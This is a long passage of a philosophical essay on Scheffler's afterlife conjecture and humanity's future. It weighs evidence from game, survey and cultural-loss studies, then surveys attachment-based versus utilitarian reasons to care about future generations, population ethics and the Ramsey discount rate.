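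This looks like a loss of long-range projects together with a turn towards other people. However, players who had quit earlier, while the game continued, also neglected their characters on their last day, so the end of their own future in the game was enough to make them do it. Scheffler's comparison claim requires a difference between players who quit and players whose game was ending.

The game isn't a fair test of that difference, because a stronger character is no use to anyone else, so a player's own departure should be enough to make building one pointless. The decline in levels gained may also have a simpler explanation. If levels take longer to gain as players advance, as they do in many such games, players will usually gain fewer on their last day than on an average earlier day.

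Few players turned to murder as the end of the game's world approached. In the last two weeks, 334 players killed a character of their own race, which the game treats as murder. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the trial. But a jump in killing other players on a player's last day was much more typical of those who left early. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions most likely to increase for them, and 48th for those who stayed. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who stayed felt some loyalty to the game.

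That loyalty may also explain why there was so little apathy. Players who found the game pointless near the end could quit, and the researchers would then have counted them as having left voluntarily. People in an infertile world would have no other world to go back to. The testers also had good reason to expect the game to return, so some of their messages may have been arrangements to meet again.

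### Young people who think humanity is doomed

Many young people say they expect the worst for humanity. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. For *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (2024), Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues asked 15,793 Americans of the same age many of the same questions. Neither team mentioned climate change in its invitations, so the surveys shouldn't have attracted mainly people already worried about it.

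| What respondents said about climate change | Ten countries, 2021 | United States, 2021 | United States, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes them think humanity is doomed | 56% | 46% | 63% |
| The things they most value will be destroyed | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Their family's security will be threatened | 52% | 35% | 56% |
| They are hesitant to have children | 39% | 36% | 52% |
| Their feelings about it harm their daily lives | 45% | 26% | 38% |

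The apparent rise in America may not be real. Most of the questions in the first survey were yes-or-no, while the second offered five answers and counted "moderately" as agreement. Someone who moderately agrees that humanity is doomed might well have answered no in 2021.

The later survey also asked about something very close to the afterlife conjecture. Because of climate change, 60% of the young Americans questioned whether the work they put into their education would matter, and 58% questioned the same about their careers. If they meant that nothing is worth doing in a world without a future, their answers are very strong evidence for Scheffler's conjecture.

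Their worries were probably more practical. About two-thirds thought climate change would make their own lives worse, 58% thought it would threaten their lives, and 63% expected fewer opportunities than their parents had. A student who expects floods and recessions may doubt that a degree will get her a job, even if she is sure humanity will survive. In the infertility scenario nobody faces these dangers, but Scheffler predicts people would still lose confidence in their work.

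Many of these young people also don't seem to believe that humanity's fate is settled. In the American survey, 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates with aggressive climate policies. Since 63% thought humanity was doomed, at least 36% of the sample said both, which is more than half of the group who thought humanity was doomed. They probably meant only that things look very bad. Few respondents had given up, since only 9% planned to do nothing about climate change.

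Low spirits may also cause gloomy beliefs. Fortune (2024) reports a survey in which 62% of Americans who called their mental health good were hopeful about the country's future, compared with 32% of those who called it poor. In the ten-country survey, people with more negative thoughts about climate change were more likely to say that it harmed their daily lives (correlation 0.32). But people who reported more harm also felt more reassured by governments (0.21), which is hard to explain unless some of these correlations come from differences between countries or from a habit of agreeing with any survey statement.

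The hesitation about having children seems to match Scheffler's prediction that people facing doomsday would be less keen to become parents. *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions* also found that people in British Columbia with more climate anxiety were less likely to want children or to be sure about having them, and that psychological distress didn't account for this. *From conception to care*, a review of 59 studies, links worry about the environment with less desire for children.

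But their reasons seem to differ from the ones Scheffler has in mind. In *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada*, researchers interviewed seven women. One, who called herself "very much a kid and babies person", didn't think she could give a child the experience of nature she wanted it to have. Another said she might change her mind if countries all over the world adopted and enforced new climate policies. Both women were thinking about what a child's life would be like, and had not become detached from the future. Their reason wouldn't apply in an infertile world, where there would be no child to worry about.

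### Expecting the end of the world

People can also say the end is near without living as if it were. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven around the world said the end was near. Eight per cent named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of these people seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they expected never to repay.

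IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that nearly a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, and also asked whether people supported extreme measures against global risks, such as devoting 10% of the country's GDP to a risk or imposing martial law. People who expected humans to bring about the end soon supported more action, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*. LatestLY's *American apocalypse* reports that people who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing to accept costly measures.

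So people who expect the end often want to prevent it, at least when they think they can. But the same article reports that people who saw no collective future were less likely to support policies such as higher taxes to cut carbon emissions. That fits the idea that people would give up long-range projects, since there is little point in paying for a future they don't expect to arrive. It doesn't show that they had lost interest in their friends or in everyday pleasures such as food.

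*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes five studies of how people react to predictions that humanity will end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article that predicted humanity's end. PsyPost reports that the researchers hid the purpose of the first study by asking about religion weeks earlier and presenting the task as one about personality and judging scientific articles.

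In the other three studies, Lifshin and colleagues got people to think about symbolic immortality, or living on through things such as their children, work or nation. This made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. Perhaps believing in an immortal soul makes humanity's end less threatening until people think about what they hoped to leave behind on earth.

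If people resist bad news because it threatens them, these results support Scheffler's suggestion that a person may be able to rely on either a personal or a collective afterlife. They also suggest he was right to limit his claims to people who expect no personal afterlife. But believers may have accepted the article more readily just because their religion teaches that the world will end. Resisting an article is also very different from losing interest in one's work. And an article about humanity's end can make readers fear for their own lives, so a better experiment would compare it with one that threatened only the reader.

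### Peoples who lost a way of life

Some communities have lost much of what they valued. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear discusses Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow, who moved onto a reservation in the 1880s as the buffalo disappeared. Plenty Coups told his biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened".

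Lear thinks this describes a loss of meaning as well as misery. The Crow had organised their lives around hunting and war, so even cooking a meal was meant to prepare people for one or the other. Once both became impossible, nothing a young man did could count as brave or cowardly in the sense his elders had taught him.

If Lear is right, people's activities can lose their point when their way of life ends. But the Crow also suffered hunger, disease and confinement, any of which could have caused their despair. In her reply to Scheffler, Shiffrin distinguishes losing the particular things people value from the end of valuing itself. The Crow suffered the first kind of loss, but they still had children, and their descendants went on valuing things.

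Plenty Coups himself remained active. He took up farming, urged young people to go to school, and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear thinks Plenty Coups hoped his people would have a good future, though he couldn't yet picture it. An infertile world would rule out even that hope, so his example is less encouraging for the last generation than it might seem.

The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked for a similar connection in youth suicide rates. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* describes their study of 196 First Nations communities in Canada between 1987 and 1992. They checked each community for six markers: whether it had pursued land claims, self-government, and control of its own schools, health care, and police and fire services, and whether it had buildings for cultural activities. The more markers a community had,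 the lower its youth suicide rate, and they found the same pattern in later data. In communities with none of the markers, rates were between 5 and 100 times the provincial average, according to *The Culture is Prevention Project*.

More than half of the communities had no youth suicides in five years, but chance could explain much of this. Suppose a community has 100 young people, each with a one in a thousand risk of dying by suicide in any year (invented numbers). We would expect 0.5 deaths in five years, so about 61% of such communities would have none by chance alone. Chance is a much less likely explanation for suicide rates that fall as the number of markers rises.

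Chandler and Lalonde saw the markers as signs of cultural continuity. *The RISC research project* notes that some of their measures concern a community's past, such as its language, while land claims concern its future. It also notes that the link doesn't prove cause and effect. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* objects that the markers may partly measure self-determination. A community that runs its own clinic may simply provide better care, and one with less poverty may find it easier to pursue a land claim.

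Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* tested the hypothesis that cultural identity protects young people, and found that it didn't. The measure was weak, since it relied on parents' impressions of how much their children valued that identity. Even if cultural continuity does save lives, it connects young people with their elders and neighbours as well as with later generations, and we can't tell from these studies which connection matters.

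### A better test

An online game could come much closer to the infertility scenario. Suppose each player could play for exactly six months, and newcomers arrived every week to replace those who left. In some game worlds, chosen at random, researchers would announce that no more newcomers were coming. Existing players would still get their full six months, so they would have no reason to hurry. Computer-controlled characters could keep the shops open as the population fell, like the robots Scheffler imagines looking after the last generation.

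In other worlds, players would learn that their own time would end early but that newcomers would keep arriving. The researchers could then compare the loss of one's own future with the loss of everyone else's. A third group would get other disappointing news, such as the destruction of a favourite city, to show how much of the reaction was ordinary sadness. Players would also need ways to help later players, such as planting slow-growing trees or training apprentices.

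| Activity | If people become apathetic | If only long-range projects suffer | If people turn to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting slow-growing trees | Less | Less | Less |
| Exploring or fighting for fun | Less | Same | Same |
| Spending time with friends | Less | Same | More |

The experiment should run for months, because Wolf predicts that people would be disoriented at first and then recover. Some worlds should have no newcomers from the beginning, to test Scheffler's guess that people who had always known they were the last generation would fare no better.

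However, few people care about the future of a game as they might care about humanity's, and all the players would have lives outside it. Researchers should therefore also describe the infertile world to a large sample, specify that everyone in that world will have a comfortable old age, and ask about activities that respondents already care about. For each activity, they could look for Scheffler's three signs that it has lost importance (weaker reasons to pursue it, less emotional investment and doubts about its worth). A comparison group would answer the same questions about the world as it is.

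Researchers should also check what respondents expected to happen to them personally. *A new empirical framework to measure beliefs about the future well‐being of humanity* found that people's expectations for the species over a thousand years follow a different course from their expectations for their own lives over ten. If respondents became discouraged even though they expected to be safe and comfortable, fear for themselves couldn't explain it.

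Such a survey could only record how people think they would react, and they may be wrong. But it could test a prediction that respondents would find hard to guess. *The motivation to protect future generations*, by Goya-Tocchetto, Markowitz and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,940 people. People keener to protect future generations reported more meaning in their lives, even after allowing for how much they thought about their own futures. If that meaning depends on humanity's survival, these people should lose the most confidence when they imagine an infertile world. If they lose no more than anyone else, the link probably has another cause, such as a tendency for contented people to be generous.

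## What should this concern count for in ethics?

Even a perfect experiment could show only how much people care about humanity's future, not whether they have good reason to care or how much weight a government should give their concern. Most philosophers who write about future generations start from beneficence, the moral reason to make people's lives go better, whoever they are. In his 2018 book, Scheffler accepts that beneficence matters, but he thinks some of our strongest reasons to care about future generations come from our attachments to things that already exist. He sorts these into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity.

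### Reasons that start from attachment

Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Crocker (2021) notes in a blog post, *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, that Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with approval. Bennett admitted to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to go on, and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped. On Scheffler's view, a woman with no children or long-term projects who felt the same would have a reason to want humanity to survive.

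Reasons of interest come from the dependence claim. If many of our activities would lose their value without future people, we have an interest in their existence, because our own lives would be emptier without them. Besides medical research and traditions, the 2018 book mentions activities that help us imagine what human societies could become. A town planner who sketches a city without cars may learn something about the city she lives in, but she would have less reason to draw it if nobody could ever build it.

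Reasons of valuation concern everything else we value. If humanity died out, there would be no more singing, jokes or family celebrations, so anyone who loves jazz has a reason to want humanity to survive, even if she dislikes most people. Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", since valuing itself would also end.

Reasons of reciprocity arise because we and future people depend on each other. They depend on us for the state of the world they inherit, and we depend on them for our confidence that what we do is worthwhile. *Motivating future-oriented actions* (Westerink, 2020) explains that Scheffler takes from John Rawls the idea that people have a deep tendency to return benefits. Scheffler thinks this tendency could extend to our successors, although he doubts that many people will notice how much they depend on those successors. He doesn't mean this as a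 moral claim.

Reciprocity is the least convincing of the four reasons. We normally return a favour because somebody did something for us, but future people would benefit us just by existing. A café owner depends on the office workers across the road, but they aren't doing her a favour by working there.

Meijers and Wolters suspect that the other reasons depend largely on love. We have an interest in humanity's survival partly because we have put so much of ourselves into projects that will outlast us, and we would hardly have done that if we didn't already care what happened after our deaths.

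### Future people without the burden

On Scheffler's account, we need future people as much as they need us. The Jewish Chronicle credits him with reversing the view, common in writing on climate change, that future people are a burden morality obliges us to take on. He doesn't deny that we have duties to them, but he thinks much of our concern for them is like that of a woman who waters her roses in a drought, usually because she wants them to live. In a 2021 chapter, he suggests that such reasons can work alongside moral ones when moral motives are too weak to get people to act.

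An essay in the New Statesman (2020) presents Scheffler's proposal as a way out of a problem about rights. If we burn less coal, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive different children. After a century or two, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. A person born into a hotter world can't easily complain that we made her worse off, because without our emissions she would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. We could appeal to beneficence instead, but according to the essay, that doesn't fully reflect how urgent the matter feels.

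Scheffler's reasons for caring about humanity's future apply even if no one would be harmed. Someone who wants later generations to live well isn't thinking of any particular member of them, and the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that our love of humanity doesn't give us reasons to be directly concerned about individual future people. But if only the fate of humanity as a whole mattered, we could leave one region uninhabitable without much regret, provided people flourished everywhere else. We need beneficence, or something like it, to give us a reason to object on behalf of the people who would live there.

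Scheffler also avoids a puzzle about adding happy people. Suppose we judge an outcome by its total wellbeing. Ten billion people with 100 units each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have two trillion, so the second outcome counts as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Judging by average wellbeing avoids it but has other strange results. If a billion people live in torment at −100, adding another billion at −90 raises the average to −95 and so counts as an improvement.

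A population axiology is a principle for ranking outcomes with different populations, and philosophers have found that all the familiar ones have unwelcome results. In "Attachment and Axiology", a chapter of the 2018 book, Scheffler contrasts the search for such a principle with his own approach, which starts from what we already value. Someone who loves humanity wants it to survive and flourish, and she can want this without deciding whether ten billion people would be better than five billion.

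Meijers and Wolters doubt that Scheffler has done without an axiology. He accepts that we also have some weaker reasons that don't depend on anyone's attachments, and he suggests that these may be reasons to keep the generations going in conditions where people can flourish. If so, a world where humanity flourishes seems to rank above one where it doesn't, which is already a small axiology, even if the ranking doesn't depend on how many people exist.

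Scheffler could reply that a person may have a reason to do something without judging that it would make the world better. For example, a man who has promised to mend his neighbour's fence should mend it even if the world would be no better for it. In a footnote to his 2012 lectures, Scheffler considers the view that human existence is so valuable that every outcome in which humanity continues is better than any in which it ends. He finds this implausible but gives no argument against it.

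Whichever side is right, Scheffler avoids the puzzles of population ethics only as long as nobody has to choose between populations of different sizes. A government deciding whether to pay people to have more children may need to know whether a larger but slightly poorer population would be better, and it can't work that out from love of humanity.

### How different are these reasons from utilitarian ones?

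Greaves defends what she calls the standard account, which is broadly utilitarian. She writes that, on a fairly conservative estimate, we can expect 10^16 future people if humanity doesn't die out early. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million would then reduce the expected number of future lives by a billion. She compares this to an event that killed a tenth of the world's population.

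She objects that Scheffler mostly describes our psychology. Saying that we love humanity is close to saying that its destruction would distress us. People who wondered why they should worry about future generations can now wonder why they should love humanity, or care whether anyone sings beautifully after they are dead.

Scheffler means more than this, because valuing something in his sense includes believing that it is valuable. If that belief is right, the attachment gives a person reasons that other people lack. Suppose a man says he is anxious about an operation because the patient is his friend. His answer depends on friendship being worthwhile, though nobody expects him to prove that it is. Devotion to a criminal gang wouldn't give anyone good reason to keep the gang going, so Scheffler's argument requires that humanity deserve our love. Meijers and Wolters aren't certain that anyone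 can show this without appealing to moral commitments.

Greaves also sees a dilemma about reasons of interest. If they are reasons of self-interest, they are independent of the other reasons, but she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to pay much attention to feeling better about our own lives when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. If we have an interest in future people only because those people already matter to us, or matter in general, she thinks this interest adds nothing to love or beneficence.

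The second half of the dilemma overlooks the interests of other people. Suppose a surgeon can save a girl whose father adores her. He would be devastated by her death only because he loves her, so the prospect of grief may add little to the reasons he already has for wanting her saved. But it gives the surgeon a further reason to operate, because saving the girl would also spare her father. Similarly, if the end of humanity would empty the lives of people now alive, each of us has a reason to prevent it for the sake of the others, even someone who wouldn't mind on her own account.

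Greaves also questions whether our lives go better because future people exist. Perhaps it is only that, given that they will exist anyway, we live better by helping them. This doubt resembles Rulli's point about lifeboats. Greaves suspects that wanting to be needed, though common, isn't obviously healthy, and suggests that we might learn to appreciate the present without asking what use it will be to anyone later.

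She mainly concludes that Scheffler overstates the difference between his account and the standard one. He complains that utilitarians make concern for the future a moral duty and rely on sympathy to motivate us. She replies that utilitarians are mainly concerned with which outcomes are better, that some of them don't use the idea of obligation at all, and that they can allow for motives other than sympathy. In her view, future generations matter, we recognise this because we are fairly decent creatures, and so we come to love humanity and take satisfaction in working for its future.

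Greaves seems right about duty and sympathy. But our attachments sometimes favour a different choice from beneficence, so they can't be only a response to the amount of wellbeing at stake. In his Oxford lectures, Scheffler borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose we can either add something worth five units without losing anything, or add something worth ten by destroying an existing thing worth five. Utilitarians are indifferent, because we end up five units better off either way. Cohen thinks every sane person has some bias in favour of the thing that already exists.

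The same bias could apply to humanity. If we could painlessly replace ourselves with an equal number of slightly happier creatures who had no connection with us, a utilitarian should welcome the exchange, but someone who loves humanity would resist it. It is debatable who would be right, but since they disagree, their reasons must differ.

### What we owe the living

Meijers and Wolters accept that Scheffler's reasons are distinct but doubt that they are very important. They imagine someone telling people in rich countries that their own values give them non-moral reasons to end global poverty. The claim would probably be true, but those reasons would be trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. Such reasons would also be easy to override, since on Scheffler's account nobody is obliged to act on them.

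The comparison works well for harms to people who will exist whatever we do, such as leaving them a poisoned water supply, but less well for extinction. Poverty has victims, but if humanity became infertile, nobody would be wronged by never being conceived. Philosophers also disagree about whether we have any moral reason to create happy people. Scheffler's reasons therefore matter most where the moral ones are most disputed. Meijers and Wolters allow for this when they call his account a second line of defence, which holds even if nobody ever solves the population puzzles.

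They also suggest how his reasons might become moral ones. Justice arguably requires us to protect one another's ability to live a good life as each of us sees it. If people now alive can't live such a life without future generations, we owe it to one another to make sure those generations exist. A laboratory that seriously risked humanity's survival would then wrong people alive today, as well as endangering the lives of people who don't exist yet.

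This idea is promising, but people build their lives around many things that others don't owe them. A devoted monarchist may find life empty in a republic, but he can't demand that his fellow citizens keep a king for his sake. Humanity's survival has a stronger claim because people with very different plans all rely on it. How much stronger depends on how many of our activities would really lose their value without it. The duty might also extend only to the near future. If our lives would go just as well with ten more generations as with ten thousand, we could satisfy it by ensuring ten.

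### Successors and final value

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) makes our reasons more personal still. He denies that the date of extinction matters impersonally, and he rejects grand stories about the purpose of the human race. He thinks people simply want successors who will think about them and their work. He sees this wish in the ordinary desire to have children, and thinks it can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, although people can take it to pathological lengths.

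This wish doesn't reach very far into the future. Suppose buried waste will make the earth uninhabitable in 3,000 years unless we spend a great deal of money now. None of us expects people that far off to think about us or our work, so we have little reason to pay of the kind Lenman describes. An ordinary duty not to kill people might still apply. Scheffler can give a further reason, because a person who loves humanity wants it to continue indefinitely.

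Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes or require us to create as many happy people as possible. He considers the idea that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Often the right response to something with final value is to preserve it. Someone who appreciates a medieval cathedral wants to maintain it, but doesn't conclude that we should build as many cathedrals as possible.

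This could help people who accept what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They could explain why extinction would be bad without saying that every extra life is an improvement. But Broome thinks neutrality has a serious problem, which Frick also discusses and which a simple example with three possible worlds can show.

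| World | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Ben never exists |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

If adding Ben is neutral, B is neither better nor worse than A. C is plausibly better than B, because Ben gains three units while Ann loses only one. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A, and adding Ben wouldn't be neutral. Someone who believes in neutrality must therefore deny that C is worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in Ann's loss and Ben's addition, and adding Ben was supposed to make no difference. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because it offsets Ann's loss.

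*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* raises a different objection, that accounts which add the final value of humanity to the value of future lives will inevitably face conflicts. A conflict could arise if all future lives were going to be miserable, because humanity's final value would still seem to count in favour of prolonging the misery. Scheffler has less trouble with this case, because people who love someone don't usually want her life to go on no matter how bad it becomes, and he says only that we want humanity to continue in conditions where it can flourish.

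### Do the heirs have to be human?

Frick also asks what it would take for humanity to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, a paper by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, he imagines generations of human beings who each start from scratch, never knowing that earlier ones existed. The species would survive, but Frick thinks we would lose much of what we mean by "humanity".

Wallace similarly thinks that the humanity we love is a species with a history, one that has sustained a complicated set of cultural and personal meanings. He therefore worries about attempts to improve human nature by genetic enhancement. Our biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, and if we changed those limits too drastically, the activities might lose their value. For example, a marathon would hardly be an achievement for people who never got tired.

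Crocker thinks culture matters more than descent. Scheffler writes of a chain in which each generation produces the next in the familiar way, though he doesn't mind whether anyone's own family line continues. Crocker imagines aliens who kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about life on earth. The descendants would be human but have none of our projects or aspirations. He thinks we would still have reasons of beneficence, and perhaps of love, to care about them, but not reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity.

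In another of Crocker's stories, aliens crash on Earth as the youngest members of the last human generation enter their seventies. The aliens eagerly study our culture and soon argue with the old people about whether Hamlet was truly mad. One of them helps Bob add to his beer bottle cap collection. Crocker thinks we might still regret our extinction, but not nearly as much. He thinks the suitability of artificial intelligence as an heir would depend almost entirely on whether it could be conscious.

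His stories fit Scheffler's remark that a new species of intelligent persons might be some consolation to us. A cancer researcher would get little comfort from such a species unless its members also got cancer, but a composer could hope that they would enjoy her music. So interest and valuation give us some reason to want heirs of almost any kind who will carry on what we care about, and only love requires them to be human.

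Some philosophers would restrict our concern to people who share our values. In Westerink's account, Avner De-Shalit argues that we care about the future of our own community because its members will carry on our ideas and customs. Westerink replies by imagining a world with only two communities, which are sometimes rivals. A meteorite is about to destroy one, but its members can still warn the other to flee. Westerink expects most people to agree that the doomed community has reason to prefer that its rivals survive.

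They would probably agree, but the rivals are living people in danger of a violent death, and common decency is enough to explain wanting to save them. A more revealing question is whether the doomed community should care if its rivals went on to have descendants.

Altshuler extends our concern to other species. Rhinos can't respond to our work or remember us, so we wouldn't live on through them as he thinks we do through other people. But he regards their survival as the next best thing, and concludes that we should care more about the species that our own survival threatens. The conclusion is attractive, but the argument is strained, because people who give money to protect rhinos generally want rhinos to exist and would think it odd to regard them as a substitute for descendants.

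### If people don't care

All four of Scheffler's reasons depend on what people already value. The evidence from games and surveys suggests a widespread but modest concern for future people. If most of us turned out not to mind much about humanity dying out, we might seem to lack these reasons.

Some people would still have these reasons without knowing it. A man who is devoted to his choir may never have thought about human extinction, but if he wants there to be choirs, he has reason to want humanity to survive. A survey that asked him only about extinction could easily miss this. Reasons of beneficence wouldn't be affected. Many Europeans in the eighteenth century were indifferent to the people their merchants enslaved, but their indifference didn't weaken those people's claims.

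Someone who has no attachment that needs a future is a harder case. Scheffler can say that this person still has the weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment. In Westerink's example, you have reasons to visit your sick friend in hospital every week, while a stranger may have reason only not to harm her. Frick's appeal to final value would apply fully to the unattached person, since something can be worth preserving whether or not they care about it.

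Cholbi argues that someone who lacks Scheffler's attachments and simply wants as much value as possible has at least as much reason as Scheffler to hope that humanity goes on. That is plausible if future lives will be good. But this person's hope depends on predicting how good those lives will be, in a way that a love of humanity may not.

Attachments also don't grow in proportion to the size of the future, though longtermists would want them to. Nobody loves humanity ten times as much on hearing that it could last ten times as long, whereas on the standard account, losing a future with ten times as many equally happy people is ten times as bad. To a person who loves humanity, a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction is a very small chance of losing one very precious thing. Parents who drive their children to school every day for a year accept a larger risk of losing them.

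Scheffler thinks it makes no sense to demand that attachment be neutral between present and future, since we can't be attached to particular things that don't exist yet. He thinks our attachments still give us reason to want humanity to continue indefinitely. Westerink thinks such reasons weaken over time, as later generations have less in common with us.

| Basis for concern | Does it apply to people who don't care? | Does it grow with the number of future people? |
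|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian beneficence | Yes | Yes |
| Scheffler's attachments | Only as weaker reasons | Not in proportion |
| Lenman's wish for successors | Apparently not | No |
| Humanity's final value | Yes | Not necessarily |

The differences matter less for the dangers that most worry longtermists. A pandemic that wiped out humanity in 2050 would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but it would also kill our friends and end every tradition we belong to. Beneficence and attachment both give us strong reasons to prevent it. The two are more likely to conflict when a danger is thousands of years away or extremely unlikely, or when the only question is how many people there will be.

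### The discount rate

Governments do sometimes turn measured concern into a weight for future people. To compare costs today with benefits later, economists often use a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the theory behind it in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

The result, *r*, is the yearly rate at which a benefit measured in money loses weight with delay. The symbol *δ* (delta) is the rate at which wellbeing itself loses weight just because it comes later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The symbol *η* (eta) describes how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, a quarter as much. The term *ηg* therefore gives future people's money less weight because they will probably be richer, not because they count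 for less.

How much future people themselves count depends on *δ*, because wellbeing *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + *δ*)^*t*. If *δ* is 0.1%, a benefit in 100 years has a weight of about 0.90. If *δ* is 1.5%, the weight is about 0.23, so more than four people would have to receive the benefit in 100 years for it to count as much as the same benefit to one person today.

Money loses weight much faster once we include growth. The table assumes that consumption per person grows by 2% a year.

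| *δ* | *η* | *r* | Value today of £1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | £125,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | £32,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | £18,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | £4,700 |

These differences can determine whether a sea wall or a carbon tax seems worth paying for. In its 2003 guidance on public projects, the British Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5%, as in the second row, and treated the risk of catastrophe as part of *δ*.

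Economists disagree about how to choose *δ*. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern chose it on ethical grounds. He saw no reason to count people's wellbeing for less because they were born later, and he used 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, preferred to base the discount rate on people's behaviour. His 2007 model combined a *δ* of 1.5% with an *η* of 2 so that the rate would match the returns people earn on investments.

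One argument for Nordhaus's approach is practical. If ordinary investments earn 5% a year and a climate project earns only 2%, we could help later generations more by investing the money and leaving them the proceeds. This works only if somebody actually leaves them the money. Another argument is democratic, that officials shouldn't replace the public's preferences with their own. But the people who will bear most of the consequences can't vote or invest yet. And market returns largely reflect how people save for themselves and their families, which may have little to do with how they think strangers in 2126 should fare.

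The studies comparing lives saved now with lives saved later address that question more directly, but people's answers also reflect their guesses about technology and risk, and change with the wording. Even a perfect measurement would show only how much people favour themselves, and they could be wrong to do so. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments.

Setting *δ* near zero can also have startling results. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that, with an *η* of 1, it can require people to save almost everything they produce. In an economy with a constant population and no technological progress, where capital earns 4% a year, saving a share *s* of output makes the economy grow at *s* × 4%. Putting this growth rate into Ramsey's formula gives *s* = (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*). With an *η* of 1 and a *δ* of 0.1%, *s* is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. Raising *η* to 2 halves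 this figure, so we can avoid such a high savings rate without giving future people less weight. Technological progress would also reduce it, because later generations would be richer without our help.

Others might conclude that morality allows each generation to favour itself to some extent. Scheffler's defence of attachment could support this, but it wouldn't support a constant discount rate. At 1.5% a year, people 200 years from now would count for about a twentieth as much as we do, and people 400 years from now about a four-hundredth. We have never met anyone in either group, and it is hard to see why our attachments should favour the nearer one by a factor of twenty.

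A strong concern for humanity's survival wouldn't necessarily show up in *δ*. Stern's 0.1% a year implies nearly a 10% chance that humanity will die out within a century. In the formula, that chance is a reason to spend less on later generations, since they may never exist to benefit, but someone who shares Scheffler's attachments would see it as a reason to spend more on making sure they exist.
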